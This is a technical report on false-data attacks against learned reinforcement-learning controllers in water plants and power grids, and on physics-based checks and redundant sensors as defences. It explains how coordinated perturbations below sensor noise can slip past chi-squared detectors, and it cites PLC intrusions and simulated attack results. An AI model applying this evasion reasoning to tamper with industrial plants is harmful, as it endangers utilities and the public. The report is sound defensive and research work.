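# Physics-based checks and redundant sensors as defences for learned plant controllers

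## What does a learned plant controller see, and how can its readings be falsified?

Waterworks, power grids and chemical plants run under automatic control. Instruments measure the process, a controller computes commands from their readings, and valves, pumps and switches carry out those commands. In most plants the controller is a fixed program that an engineer wrote. A learned controller replaces that program with a control policy, usually a neural network trained by reinforcement learning.

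A reading is the value that a sensor channel delivers to the controller, whether or not it is true. Readings are the controller's only information about the plant, so an attacker who alters them can make a sound controller issue a harmful command. Two defences test the readings before the controller acts on them. Physics-based checks test whether the readings fit the way the plant can behave, and redundant sensors make it possible to test whether the readings agree with one another. Engineers developed most of these defences for conventional controllers, so it is unclear how well they work for learned ones.

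### Once round the control loop

A water tank in a room-sized treatment testbed, used by Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016) in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, illustrates the whole control loop. A valve, either open or shut, lets water in. A pump, either on or off, takes water out, and a sensor measures the level. The low mark is at 0.5 m and the high mark at 0.8 m, and the tank overflows at 1.1 m. When the level reading reaches the high mark, the controller closes the valve. The controller is a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that runs fixed rules, not learned ones.

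The rim is 0.3 m above the high mark. To flood the floor, an attacker has to keep the reading at least 0.3 m below the true level when the reading reaches 0.8 m.

Urbina and colleagues give each step of the loop a symbol. The plant has a true physical value *z*, here the level. The sensor sends a reading *y* over the network. The controller applies its rule *K* and sends a command *u* = *K*(*y*). The actuator (the valve or pump) makes a physical change *v*. Without an attack, *y* matches *z* apart from noise, and *v* matches *u*. An attack breaks one of these links. False readings make *y* differ from *z*, a corrupted controller sends a *u* that is not *K*(*y*), and a hijacked pump makes a change *v* that does not match *u*.

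Real plants stack many such loops. NIST, the US standards institute, notes in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) that one loop can set the target, or set point, for another, and that cycle times run from milliseconds to minutes. Operators watch the process and change set points from screens. A learned controller could therefore drive a valve directly or choose set points for simpler controllers beneath it. In the second arrangement, at least one PLC sits between the learned controller and the sensors.

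In *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology* (2025), the US and Australian cyber security agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC) and seven partner agencies tell operators to limit AI's active control of a plant when no human is in the loop. They also note that some modern PLCs already run small pre-trained models for jobs such as load balancing.

### A proportional-integral controller and a learned policy

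The workhorse of conventional control is the proportional-integral (PI) controller. It takes the error *e*, the set point minus the reading, and computes

*u*ₖ = *K*ₚ·*e*ₖ + *K*ᵢ·(*e*₁ + *e*₂ + … + *e*ₖ).

The proportional term reacts to the present error. The integral term adds up past errors and keeps adjusting the output until the error is zero. An engineer tunes two numbers, *K*ₚ and *K*ᵢ, and can work out on paper what a false reading will do. The damage is proportionate to the false offset. If an attacker adds a constant 5 cm to the level reading of a tank under PI control, the controller brings the *reading* to the set point and the true level settles 5 cm too low.

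A reinforcement-learning policy is instead produced by training. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) defines a policy as a mapping from states to actions, which training adjusts to collect as much reward as possible over time. The state here means the physical quantities that determine how the plant will evolve, such as levels, temperatures and voltages. For the tank, a designer might reward every minute the level stays between the two marks and subtract something for pumping costs. The training algorithm tries commands, usually in a simulator, and shifts the network's weights towards those that earned more reward. The trained network may take dozens of readings at once and has far too many weights for anyone to tune or inspect by hand. No rule relates the size of a change in a reading to the size of the resulting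 change in the command.

This procedure also does not teach the policy to detect false readings. If the simulator never falsified sensor readings, training never rewarded the policy for detecting a disagreement between two sensors.

### Where an attacker can alter a reading

Someone who can reach a sensor can falsify its reading physically, for example by warming a thermometer or blocking a pressure tap. They need no network access or knowledge of protocols, but they have to visit the site and can normally falsify only one channel per instrument. Encryption doesn't prevent this attack, because the value is already false when the sensor digitises it.

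Urbina and colleagues inserted a malicious device into the network ring between the field devices and the PLC of their testbed. The ring's protocol did not authenticate messages, so the device could intercept readings and commands and substitute its own. In the attacked stage, the PLC starts dosing acid when the pH reading rises above 7.05 and stops when it falls below 6.95. The device sent a falsely high pH reading, so the PLC correctly followed its rule and kept the acid pump running until the water became dangerously acidic. Water below pH 5 would damage filtration membranes, pipes and even sensor probes.

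An attacker on a network link has access to every unauthenticated channel that crosses it. Before changing anything, the attacker can record genuine traffic to learn what normal looks like. The attacker can then alter commands as well as readings. In another experiment, the acid pump kept running after it was sent stop commands, while its reported status showed that it had stopped.

**In the programmable controller.** An attacker who can rewrite the program of a programmable logic controller (PLC) controls both what it does and the data it sends to other systems. This entry point has the most evidence from working plants. In the FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), seven US agencies describe intruders who reached PLCs exposed to the internet, changed their logic and falsified the data on operators' screens.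 At one site, the malicious program kept the ordinary control logic working but overrode the instructions that held the process within safe limits. The changes also disabled shutdown and alarm logic, so systems could enter unsafe conditions without warning to the operators.

CISA observed malicious activity against more than 100 internet-exposed US water and wastewater systems in July 2026, most often through PLCs connected directly to a cellular modem, according to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026). The FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) records that utilities reported loss of pressure and flooding. These intrusions worked by tampering with PLC programs, and none of the three accounts describes an attack on a learned controller.

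They still matter for learned controllers. A policy that runs on a supervisory server gets its readings through PLCs like these, and a compromised PLC can feed it any readings the attacker chooses. If the policy runs inside the PLC, the attacker can overwrite its commands directly and hardly needs false readings. Likewise, a defensive check protects nothing if it runs on a device the attacker controls.

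### The state-adversarial decision process

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) formalise the problem in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. They start from the Markov decision process, the usual model of reinforcement learning, which has a set of states *S*, a set of actions *A*, a reward *R*, a discount factor *γ* below 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and a probability *p*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) of moving to state *s*′ after action *a* in state *s*. The policy *π*(*a* | *s*) gives the probability of taking action *a* in state *s*.

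The state-adversarial version adds an attacker *ν* and a budget *B*:

- The attacker replaces the true state *s* with a false one, *ν*(*s*).
- The policy chooses its action from the false state: *a* ~ *π*(· | *ν*(*s*)).
- The plant moves on from the true state: *s*′ ~ *p*(· | *s*, *a*).
- The false state must lie in the permitted set: *ν*(*s*) ∈ *B*(*s*).

The water responds to the policy's actions according to its true state *s*, even when the policy receives a false state *ν*(*s*). The difference between the two states is the perturbation. A common attack budget allows any perturbation of size at most *ε*, written ‖*ν*(*s*) − *s*‖ ≤ *ε*.

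How dangerous the attacker is depends heavily on this budget, which the analyst has to choose. If the tank's attacker has an *ε* of 1 cm, the PLC closes the inlet at a true level of 0.81 m at the latest, well below the rim. A flood requires an *ε* of 30 cm. A check on the readings in effect sets the budget by engineering instead of by assumption, because an attacker who wants to stay hidden can then deliver only values that pass. However, the formal budget limits how far a reading can be from the *true* state, whereas a check compares the reading with a *prediction*, which may itself have drifted from the truth.

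Two simplifications limit how directly the model applies to a plant. First, the policy receives a complete, though false, state, while real sensors usually measure only part of the state. Second, Zhang and colleagues assume that the perturbation depends only on the current state, so their analysis excludes attackers with memory, such as one who tracks how close a test has come to raising an alarm and adjusts the next perturbation accordingly.

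Within those limits, the worst attacker can reduce the policy's reward by at most *α* times the largest change that a permitted perturbation can make to its action probabilities, measured on a scale from 0 to 1. Here *α* = 2[1 + *γ*/(1 − *γ*)²] times the largest possible reward in one step. With *γ* = 0.99, *α* is about 19,800 times the largest one-step reward, but no policy can lose more than 200 times that reward. The bound is therefore informative only if no permitted perturbation shifts the action probabilities by more than about 1%. In practice it is useful as a guide to training, because it shows that a policy whose actions barely change under small perturbations can lose little reward.

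### Residual, state estimator and alarm threshold

A **residual** is the difference between a reading *y* and the value *ŷ* that a model predicts for it: *r* = *y* − *ŷ*. Suppose the tank's inlet has been open for a while with the pump off. The model, which balances inflow against outflow, predicts a level of 0.65 m, but the sensor reads 0.63 m, so the residual is −0.02 m. Sensor noise, a leak, an error in the model or an attacker could have caused it, and we can't tell which from the residual alone.

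A **state estimator** is an algorithm that infers the state from readings, past commands and a model of the plant. It is needed because many quantities that matter have no sensor of their own, and because every sensor is noisy. For a plant that behaves roughly linearly, a typical estimator computes

*x̂*ₖ₊₁ = *A*·*x̂*ₖ + *B*·*u*ₖ + *L*·(*y*ₖ − *C*·*x̂*ₖ).

*x̂* is the estimated state. The matrix *A* describes how the plant evolves on its own, *B* (a matrix here, not the attacker's budget) describes the effect of commands, and *C* gives the readings that a state should produce. The term in brackets is the residual, and *L* sets how much each residual corrects the estimate. Urbina and colleagues point out that much work on power grids ignores change over time and fits the state to many readings taken at one moment.

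Engineers used estimator residuals to detect broken equipment long before they used them to detect intruders; *Stealthy Sensor Attacks on IoT-Enabled Model Predictive Control of Perishable-Goods Production* calls the idea classical in fault detection. Unlike a fault, an attacker can choose the sensor errors to influence the estimate. In the formula, each false reading enters the estimate through *L*, and the next prediction starts from the corrupted estimate.

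An **alarm threshold** is the value of a test statistic above which a check raises an alarm. A stateless test compares the size of each residual with the threshold separately. A stateful test accumulates residuals over time, so a small error in one direction can eventually raise an alarm if it persists. Lowering the threshold limits how far an attacker can falsify readings without being detected, but it also produces more false alarms. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, a stateless test that runs once a second raises a false alarm about every 17 minutes. Because a percentage can make false alarms seem rarer than they are, Urbina and colleagues measure the average time between them.

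### Defending the readings or hardening the policy

Checking readings against physics means computing residuals from a process model or a conservation law and raising an alarm when they grow too large. This needs no new instruments, but its reliability is limited by the accuracy of the model. Comparing sensors means measuring the same quantity, or related ones, with several instruments and checking whether they disagree. This works to the extent that the attacker cannot alter all of them, so a trusted channel, one that the attacker is assumed unable to alter, is very useful. Filtering gives the policy a cleaned-up value, such as a state estimate, in place of the raw reading, and need not raise an alarm. It reduces the effect of a perturbation, but it may also delay the controller's response to a real change.

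Physics-based checks and redundant sensors don't change the policy's weights, so a plant operator can add them to a controller bought from a vendor. An alarm also lets the operator switch to a simpler, verified fallback controller.

Adversarial training changes the policy instead. The trainer attacks the policy during training in the hope that it will learn to act sensibly under later attacks. Zhang and colleagues found that the naive version often made training unstable or gave little protection against strong attacks. They cite an earlier attempt on the video game Pong, where scores run from −21 to +21, that raised the score under attack only from −21 to −5. Their own method penalises the policy during training whenever a permitted perturbation would change its actions much. It did considerably better across ten environments, and in several of them it improved performance even without an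 attacker. The environments were Atari games and simulated robot tasks, so these tests did not cover plant control.

Even a perfectly trained policy cannot recover information that the attacker has removed. If a reading of 0.7 m could equally come from a true level of 0.7 m or 1.0 m, the policy can at best pick a command that is tolerable in both cases, and that command may be a poor one when the reading is correct. A hardened policy also raises no alarm, so the operator may never learn that someone is tampering with the plant. Adding a check narrows the range of false readings that an attacker can deliver unnoticed, which leaves training a smaller range to cover.

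## How can a change smaller than sensor noise alter the controller's action?

Sensors are noisy, so a check that compares readings with predictions has to tolerate small residuals, and an attacker can hide perturbations among them. Small perturbations on many sensors can together change the controller's action if they all push the command the same way, even though each looks harmless alone. For example, if a level sensor's readings normally scatter by 1 cm, an extra 3 mm is hardly noticeable.

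### Why noise cancels and a coordinated shift adds up

Suppose a controller computes one command from *n* readings and, near the current operating point, raising any reading by one unit raises the command by *g*. Each reading carries random noise with standard deviation *σ*, independent of the noise in the other readings.

Some of the noise pushes the command up and some pushes it down, so much of it cancels. The variances add, which gives the command a variance of *n*·*g*²*σ*² and a standard deviation of √*n*·*gσ*. If an attacker adds *cσ* to every reading, the changes all push the command the same way and move it by *n*·*c*·*gσ*, which is *c*√*n* times the typical effect of noise.

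With 25 readings, noise typically moves the command by 5*gσ*. A coordinated shift of 0.3*σ* per reading moves it by 25 × 0.3*gσ* = 7.5*gσ*. The coordinated shift therefore moves the command 1.5 times as far as noise typically does, even though it changes each reading by less than a third of the noise level.

A stateless test might not detect the attack. A common test statistic for many channels is chi-squared, the sum of the squared residuals after each is divided by *σ*. Without an attack, the statistic for 25 readings averages 25 and exceeds about 44 in 1% of samples, so an operator who accepts that false-alarm rate sets the alarm threshold at 44. The attack adds an average of 25 × 0.3² = 2.25, which raises the chance of an alarm on any one sample from 1% to only about 2.4%.

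The test does badly because it squares each small shift separately and gives no extra weight to the direction the controller is sensitive to. A defender who knew the controller's sensitivities could add up the residuals in that direction and catch the shift in about 20% of samples at the same false-alarm rate. A stateful test also does better if the perturbation persists.

These figures assume that:

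- the attacker can alter all 25 channels and knows which way each reading moves the command;
- the controller responds linearly over the range of the shift;
- the noise is independent across channels;
- the predictions behind the residuals are accurate and have not absorbed the attack.

An attacker who changes each reading by 0.3*σ* must alter 17 of the 25 channels just to match the typical effect of noise. The attack is also weaker when the controller is more sensitive to some readings than to others. If reading *i* has sensitivity *gᵢ*, the advantage over noise becomes *c*·Σ|*gᵢ*| / √(Σ*gᵢ*²), where *c* is the change per reading in units of *σ*. This falls to *c* when a single reading dominates. The attacker also loses the advantage if a shared power supply disturbs all the sensors together, because the noise then adds up as well.

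The attack's effect is more limited when the controller has few inputs. In the 25-reading example, noise alone pushes the command up by 7.5*gσ* or more in about 7% of samples. The attack raises that share to half, and it keeps pushing the same way while the noise keeps changing sign. This can do real harm, but the controller already makes the same wrong move occasionally. With 1,000 readings, the same 0.3*σ* shift moves the command 9.5 times as far as noise typically does, a change that noise alone would practically never cause. Alignment is therefore most dangerous for controllers with hundreds of inputs, such as those of large grids.

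The argument comes from image recognition. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed that the effect of a capped change to every input grows in proportion to the number of inputs, while zero-mean noise has an expected effect of zero. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, measured the change by its overall length instead. They proved that noise in a random direction must be about √*d* times as large as the smallest adversarial change to alter a classifier's decision, where *d* is the number of inputs. The proof covers linear classifiers and nonlinear ones whose decision boundaries are nearly flat.

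### What a neural policy adds

Linear models are also vulnerable. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate. Shifting every pixel by a quarter of its range in the worst direction raised the error rate to 99%. Linear controllers have a similar problem with disturbances to the plant. *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control* (2022) derives bounds on how much normal performance a designer must give up to withstand the worst case. The loss is large when disturbances can strongly excite one mode of the controlled plant. A follow-up, *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Control and Estimation* (2023), also covers disturbances to the measurements.

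An engineer can read a linear controller's sensitivities off its equations and limit them, but a neural policy has different sensitivities at every operating point, none of them chosen by a designer. Two properties determine how vulnerable the policy is to small changes in its inputs.

**Local gain** is how far the command moves per unit change in the readings around one operating point. The sum *G* = Σ|*gᵢ*|*σᵢ* relates this gain to noise by weighting the command's sensitivity to each reading, *gᵢ*, by the standard deviation of that sensor's noise, *σᵢ*. *G* is the change in the command when every reading moves by one standard deviation in the worst direction. In the example above, *G* is 25*gσ*. A network's local gain can be small when a tank is half full and very large when the level is near 0.7 m.

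Training can make a controller very sensitive to some small input changes without normal operation ever revealing it. For example, if two level sensors always agree in the simulator, a policy could learn to compute its command as 50 times the first reading minus 49 times the second. When the level rises by 1 cm, the command rises by one unit, which is reasonable. But if an attacker raises the first reading by 1 cm and lowers the second by 1 cm, the command jumps by 99 units. Training in a noiseless simulator does nothing to discourage such a policy, whereas realistic noise would discourage it by making its commands jittery.

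A policy that chooses from a list of discrete actions scores each one and takes the action with the highest score. Its **decision margin**, *D*, is the gap between the best score and the runner-up. If *dᵢ* is the sensitivity of *D* to reading *i*, and *σᵢ* is the standard deviation of that reading's noise, then the action changes once every reading has moved by about *D* / Σ|*dᵢ*|*σᵢ* standard deviations in the direction that reduces *D*. For example, if *D* is 6 and changes by 1 for each standard deviation on each of 25 readings, a shift of 0.24*σ* per reading reduces it to zero.

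A small sensor error can also change the action of a fixed rule. At a true level of 0.795 m, a 5 mm error is enough to make the treatment testbed's PLC close its inlet valve. But the engineer chose the 0.8 m threshold, and closing the valve slightly early does no harm. In a learned policy, the boundary between actions may lie anywhere, and the action on the other side may be very different. Qu, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Minimalistic Attacks*, changed a game-playing policy's move from right to left by altering a single pixel. Alignment cannot explain that result, because only one input changed.

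### How to measure gain and margin

The simplest way to measure the policy's sensitivity to a reading requires only the ability to query the policy. The operator queries it once with the reading raised slightly and once with it lowered by the same amount, then divides the difference between the two outputs by the difference between the two readings. For 25 readings, this takes 50 queries. Using the action scores instead of the command as the output gives the sensitivities for the decision margin. An operator would repeat the measurement over a long log of plant states and examine the worst ones, since an attacker can wait for a vulnerable moment.

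These slopes hold only close to the point where they were measured. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that image classifiers bend more along adversarial directions than along random ones, so the slope at the starting point can mislead. Two further methods bracket the true worst case:

- A search takes repeated small steps in the most damaging direction while staying within the permitted range. It shows that the action can change at least that much.
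- A certificate uses a mathematical bound on the network's output over the whole permitted range. It proves that the action cannot change by more than that.

Zhang and colleagues report the share of a policy's actions that are certified, meaning that no input change within a set limit can alter them. For ordinary policies on four Atari games, with each pixel allowed to change by one brightness level out of 255, that share was zero. A share of zero does not prove that attacks will succeed, since one of their hardened Pong policies also had no certified actions but kept a perfect score under attack.

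### Random noise against directed perturbations

If direction matters as much as the derivation suggests, a directed perturbation should do far more damage than random noise of the same size. Older benchmark results from Zhang and colleagues support this. A simulated one-legged robot scored 3,168 without an attack, 2,915 under random noise, and 734 under the strongest directed attack within the same size limit.

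Chen, Arnold and colleagues (2021) ran the comparison on simulated power grids in *Understanding the Safety Requirements for Learning-based Power Systems Operations*. On a 39-bus grid (a bus is a connection point), three controllers set generators, inverters and batteries to keep voltages within limits. The team capped perturbations to the normalised readings at 0.05. Two controllers were learned policies, trained with the algorithms PPO and A2C. The third was a model predictive controller, which calculates its commands from an approximate model of the grid. The table gives average rewards over 200 test samples, and values closer to zero are better.

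| Controller | No attack | Random noise | Directed perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model predictive | −1.41 | −1.55 | −2.44 |
| Learned, PPO | −2.91 | −1.72 | −15.44 |
| Learned, A2C | −1.42 | −2.22 | −8.21 |

The directed attack reduced the model-based controller's reward by about 1 point and the learned policies' rewards by roughly 7 and 13. Alignment works against all three controllers, so the difference is consistent with learned policies having steeper local gain, although Chen and colleagues did not measure the gain directly. The results also varied a lot between samples, with a standard deviation of 12.5 for the PPO policy's reward under the directed attack.

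They also attacked a learned policy that reroutes power by switching lines. It lasted 17.9 steps on average without an attack, 14.4 with random noise and 4.9 with directed perturbations. The scores of its leading actions were nearly equal, so a small change in the readings could change which action scored highest. However, the policy was already a poor controller, since it lasted only about 18 steps on clean readings.

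One experiment gives a rough check on the size of the effect. In *A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Broda-Milian, Dagdougui and Al-Mallah (2024) attacked policies that control the charging and discharging of a house battery based on 31 inputs. For random noise to change the policy's actions about as often as a directed attack, the cap on its size had to be almost 10 times higher. If that noise was uniform over the permitted range, and all 31 inputs had equal weight, the predicted factor from alignment would be √(3 × 31), or about 9.6. The close match is probably partly luck, since the inputs surely do not have equal weight.

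An attacker may not need to recalculate the perturbation at each step. In *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Tekgul, Wang and colleagues (2021) computed one fixed perturbation in advance and added it to every state of an Atari game. With the perturbation capped at 0.01, the policy sometimes lost its entire score. In a plant, the equivalent would be a constant offset on each sensor, which could be mistaken for poor calibration.

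### When a changed action does little harm

Changing a controller's actions does not necessarily damage the plant. In the battery experiment, one kind of attack changed about 99% of the policy's actions, but electricity use rose only from 88% to between 91% and 93% of what the building would use without the controller. Most of the wrong actions set a charging rate only slightly different from the original one.

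Broda-Milian and colleagues then tried to reverse the controller's decisions, so that the battery charged when it should discharge. By changing each input by at most 5% of its range, they reversed 96% of the decisions of a policy with continuous actions, and electricity use rose to 124% of the level without a controller. The attack did less damage to a policy with 20 discrete actions, where electricity use was 96% of that level. When they capped the changes at 3% and added other limits to keep the inputs plausible, the attack raised electricity use by about 10 percentage points for a continuous policy and 2.5 for a discrete one, both trained with PPO.

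Discrete actions can also protect a controller. A perturbation too small to change which action ranks highest has no effect, whereas a continuous policy responds to every change. This comparison is imperfect because the continuous PPO policy needed a different reward and 80 times as much training. Still, the risk seems to depend on how much the second-best action differs from the best one. For a battery, the second-best action is usually the next charging rate, while for a grid it may be a different switch.

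More recent work on power grids shows that directed perturbations can fail. In *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025) tested a learned policy that recommends actions to relieve overloaded lines on a simulated 14-bus grid. They ran 35 episodes, each up to four weeks long (8,064 five-minute steps). One attacker shifted every reading by up to 10% at every step to make the policy's best action look worse. The policy kept more than 90% of its normal reward and survival time. The attack changed only 1.7 actions per 1,000 steps, compared with 6.1 for random faults that occurred with a 20% chance at each step.

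A second attacker, itself trained by reinforcement learning, cut both reward and survival time to below 30% of normal. It chose when to attack and which wrong action to aim for, so timing probably accounts for some of the damage. But it could also replace up to three readings with zero or a very large number, so the result doesn't show that small perturbations can make this policy fail.

Timing matters because a wrong action leaves the plant in a worse state, from which the controller must make its next decision. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this compounding of errors as a recurring theme that distinguishes attacks on reinforcement learning from attacks on ordinary classifiers.

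The largest recent performance losses come from voltage control. Chung and Zhang (2026), in *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control*, attacked a learned policy on a simulated 123-bus network with full knowledge of its weights. They altered only the voltage readings, by at most 10% of the nominal voltage. The attack increased voltage violations over 50 simulated days from 650 to 5,437.

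They also compared a one-step attack with one that refined its direction over 20 steps. The one-step attack pushed 92% of the altered readings to the cap and caused 3,000 violations, while the refined attack pushed only 44% to the cap but caused 5,437 violations. The refined attack's better direction made up for its smaller perturbations. However, the one-step attack lowered the policy's reward slightly more, so which attack is more damaging depends on the measure. A policy trained against the refined attack had no violations under either attack.

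### How large were these perturbations compared with sensor noise?

None of these plant experiments set the size of its perturbations from measured sensor noise, so any conversion needs an assumption about the instruments.

| Experiment | Cap on each reading | In multiples of sensor noise |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 0.05 on normalised readings | Cannot be converted: no noise level or physical scale |
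| Broda-Milian and colleagues | 0.03 to 0.05 of the input's range | About 4 to 7, for a thermometer with 0.3 °C noise and a 40 °C yearly range |
| Tjhay and colleagues | 10% of the reading | 10, for a meter with 1% noise |
| Chung and Zhang | 0.1 of nominal voltage | 10, for a meter with 1% noise |

The voltage perturbations were not smaller than the noise. The permitted band is only 0.05 either side of nominal, so a meter noisy enough to hide a change of 0.1 would be useless for voltage control. Tjhay and colleagues chose 10% because earlier work had reported that a grid's state estimator misses changes up to that size, but that result describes one detector rather than sensor noise.

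The battery experiment comes closest to testing a change smaller than sensor noise. Fifteen of its 31 inputs are forecasts of weather and prices. In the table's example, a cap of 0.03 represents 1.2 °C, and a day-ahead temperature forecast can easily be wrong by that much. For the forecast inputs, the perturbation may well have been smaller than the usual forecast error.

The experiments therefore support part of the argument. In most of them, the direction of a perturbation mattered much more than its size, and some learned policies were far more sensitive than a model-based controller. So far, only the derivation supports the claim that a perturbation below the noise on every channel can seriously damage a plant. A simple test would be to measure each sensor's noise, cap each perturbation at, say, 0.3*σ*, and compare the damage with that from noise alone.

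## How do physical laws and process models expose a false reading?

A model of the plant defines which readings are possible. The simplest models set limits for each channel separately. Richer models relate several channels to one another, to the commands and to past values, so fewer false readings would pass the check. The plant results in this section come from plants under conventional control, and the grid results come from simulated measurements with no controller acting on them. The section therefore has no detection results from a plant run by a learned controller.

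### Range and rate limits

A range limit requires only the dimensions of the plant. The tank from the treatment testbed overflows at 1.1 m, so a level reading of 1.4 m must be wrong. A rate limit also requires the largest flow that the pipes can carry. Suppose the tank has a base of 1.5 m² and its inlet delivers 2.7 m³ an hour. With the inlet open and the pump off, the level rises by 1.8 m an hour, or 0.5 mm a second, and apart from noise, a correct reading can never rise faster than that.

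Range and rate limits catch impossible values and sudden jumps, but they miss a false value that changes slowly or not at all. *Efficient Cyber Attacks Detection in Industrial Control Systems Using Lightweight Neural Networks* (2019) describes a recorded attack on the Secure Water Treatment (SWaT) testbed at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. The attackers fixed the level reading at 700 mm while the outlet pump ran for 20 minutes. The constant reading was within range and broke no rate limit.

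### Conservation of mass and energy

Water that enters a tank either stays there or leaves, so

area × (change in level per second) = inflow − outflow.

*Survey and New Directions for Physics-Based Attack Detection in Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016) uses this balance to check level readings in SWaT. Once a second, the model takes the last level, adds the net inflow divided by the area, and compares the result with the next reading.

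With the numbers above, a level of 0.5 m should become 0.5005 m after one second of filling. If an attacker sends a reading of 0.1 m instead, the residual is 0.1 − 0.5005 = −0.4005 m. When Urbina and colleagues carried out this attack, the PLC responded to the low reading by letting in more water, and the residual rose far above the alarm threshold.

The balance also exposes the frozen reading. If the inlet is shut and the pump removes 2.7 m³ an hour, the level should fall by 0.6 m in 20 minutes. The balance then predicts a level of 0.1 m, but the sensor channel still shows 0.7 m.

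Predicting over a longer period makes a slower attack easier to detect. Suppose the tank is filling from 0.5 m and the attacker makes the reading rise at half the true speed. After 20 minutes the reading reaches 0.8 m and the PLC closes the inlet, but the water is already at the rim. If each prediction starts from the previous reading, the residual is only −0.25 mm per second, which ordinary sensor noise would hide. If the check instead starts from a level known to be correct and adds up the flows over the full 20 minutes, the residual is −0.3 m.

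The model's own errors also accumulate over longer predictions. If the flow figure is 1% too high, the predicted level is 6 mm too high after 20 minutes of filling and 18 cm too high after 10 hours, when 27 m³ has passed through the inlet. A designer can restart the prediction regularly or use a stateful test such as CUSUM, which adds up residuals after subtracting an allowance for normal error.

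The same kind of balance applies to heat. A 21 kW heater warms 1,000 kg of water by about 0.3 °C a minute, so a temperature reading that stays flat for 10 minutes with the heater on leaves a residual of about 3 °C. This balance is less exact than the tank's because some heat escapes through the walls, usually unmeasured.

The designer also has to choose a source for the flow figures. Flow meters are accurate, but an attacker may be able to alter their readings too. In SWaT, each flow is nearly constant when its valve or pump is on, so Urbina and colleagues calculated the flow from the control actions. With this method, a valve that does not respond to its command also produces a residual.

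### Invariants between actuators and sensors

An invariant is a condition that must hold whenever the plant is in a given state. In *Assessing the Effectiveness of Attack Detection at a Hackfest*, Adepu and Mathur (2018) tested a set of invariants on SWaT. One requires the inlet's flow meter to show flow whenever the inlet valve is open. Another requires a filter's feed pump to be off whenever the pressure drop across the filter exceeds a limit. The set also included the tank's mass balance, which triggers an alarm when the average size of the residual over several readings exceeds a threshold.

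Coarse rules such as "an open valve means flow" catch a false flow reading of zero but miss one at half the true value. They need little modelling, though, and an operator can see from the broken rule which valve or tank to inspect.

Adepu and Mathur wrote the invariants by hand from the plant's design and ran them inside the PLCs, alongside the fixed control program. For the second of two hackfests, they added a copy that read from the historian, the server that archives plant data. Outside teams designed the hackfest attacks and earned more points for getting past more defences.

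| Attacks | Launched | Detected in the PLCs | Detected at the historian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adepu and Mathur's own tests | 37 | 33 | Not tested |
| 2016 hackfest | 18 | 10 | Not tested |
| 2017 hackfest | 31 | 21 | 24 |

The detection rate in the PLCs fell from 89% in the designers' own tests to 63% across the two hackfests. Part of the drop came from attacks that did not disturb the process while observers were watching, which made up six of the eight missed in 2016. Some of these only blanked an operator's screen. The other two exploited gaps in the rules. In one, a team ran the wrong chemical dosing pump undetected because no invariant covered water chemistry.

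The 2017 results show that where a check runs affects which attacks it catches. Both copies caught all four attacks on tank levels. The copy in the PLCs missed all three attacks on data in the historian, because the PLCs never received the falsified values. Both copies missed all four attacks on the remote input and output modules. These attacks, which included pulling out cables, each lasted a few seconds, during which the PLC kept using its last stored values. A learned controller on a supervisory server would be in a similar position to the historian, so a check protecting it has to test the values that reach the server.

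There is much less evidence about false alarms. The judges recorded only successful attacks, so nobody knows how many other alarms the detector raised during the events. Adepu and Mathur saw no false alarms in normal operation after the 2017 event, but they did not count alarms caused by a valve that sometimes opened too slowly. An operator who had to investigate those alarms might well count them as false. *Towards Systematically Deriving Defence Mechanisms from Functional Requirements of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) also reports no false positives on SWaT, but it used only two invariants, applied through trained classifiers.

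Many other detectors have results only on a public SWaT recording, which is an easier test than the hackfests. According to *No Need to Know Physics* (2020), the recording covers seven normal days and four days with 36 attacks, and samples 51 channels every second. *Security in Process* (2019) counts 26 attacks that altered a single point in a single stage. All the other channels still gave true readings, so the altered one had a good chance of breaking any rule that linked it to them. *Efficient Cyber Attacks Detection in Industrial Control Systems Using Lightweight Neural Networks* adds that the attackers usually made no attempt to hide the physical effects. A high score on this recording is therefore weak evidence that a detector would catch a careful attacker.

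### Power-grid state estimation

In a power grid, the laws of circuits relate every flow to the voltages at the two ends of a line. Operators usually have more readings than unknown voltages, and the surplus makes a check possible even within a single snapshot. Zografopoulos, Largman and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems*, write the standard model as

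*z* = *h*(*x*) + *e*.

Here *z* is the list of *m* readings, *x* is the state (the size and phase angle of the voltage at each bus), *h* gives the readings that a state should produce, and *e* is measurement error. The state estimator looks for the state that fits the readings best, giving precise instruments more weight. This weighted least-squares estimate, *x̂*, minimises

Σ (*zᵢ* − *hᵢ*(*x*))² / *σᵢ*²,

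where *σᵢ* is the standard deviation of the noise in reading *i*. For a real grid, a computer has to find the minimum by repeated approximation. A common simplification treats the flows as proportional to differences in phase angle. The model becomes *z* = *Hx* + *e*, with a fixed matrix *H*, and the estimate has an exact formula, which Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Physically Consistent Null Space Alignment*, give as

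*x̂* = (*H*ᵀ*R*⁻¹*H*)⁻¹*H*ᵀ*R*⁻¹*z*.

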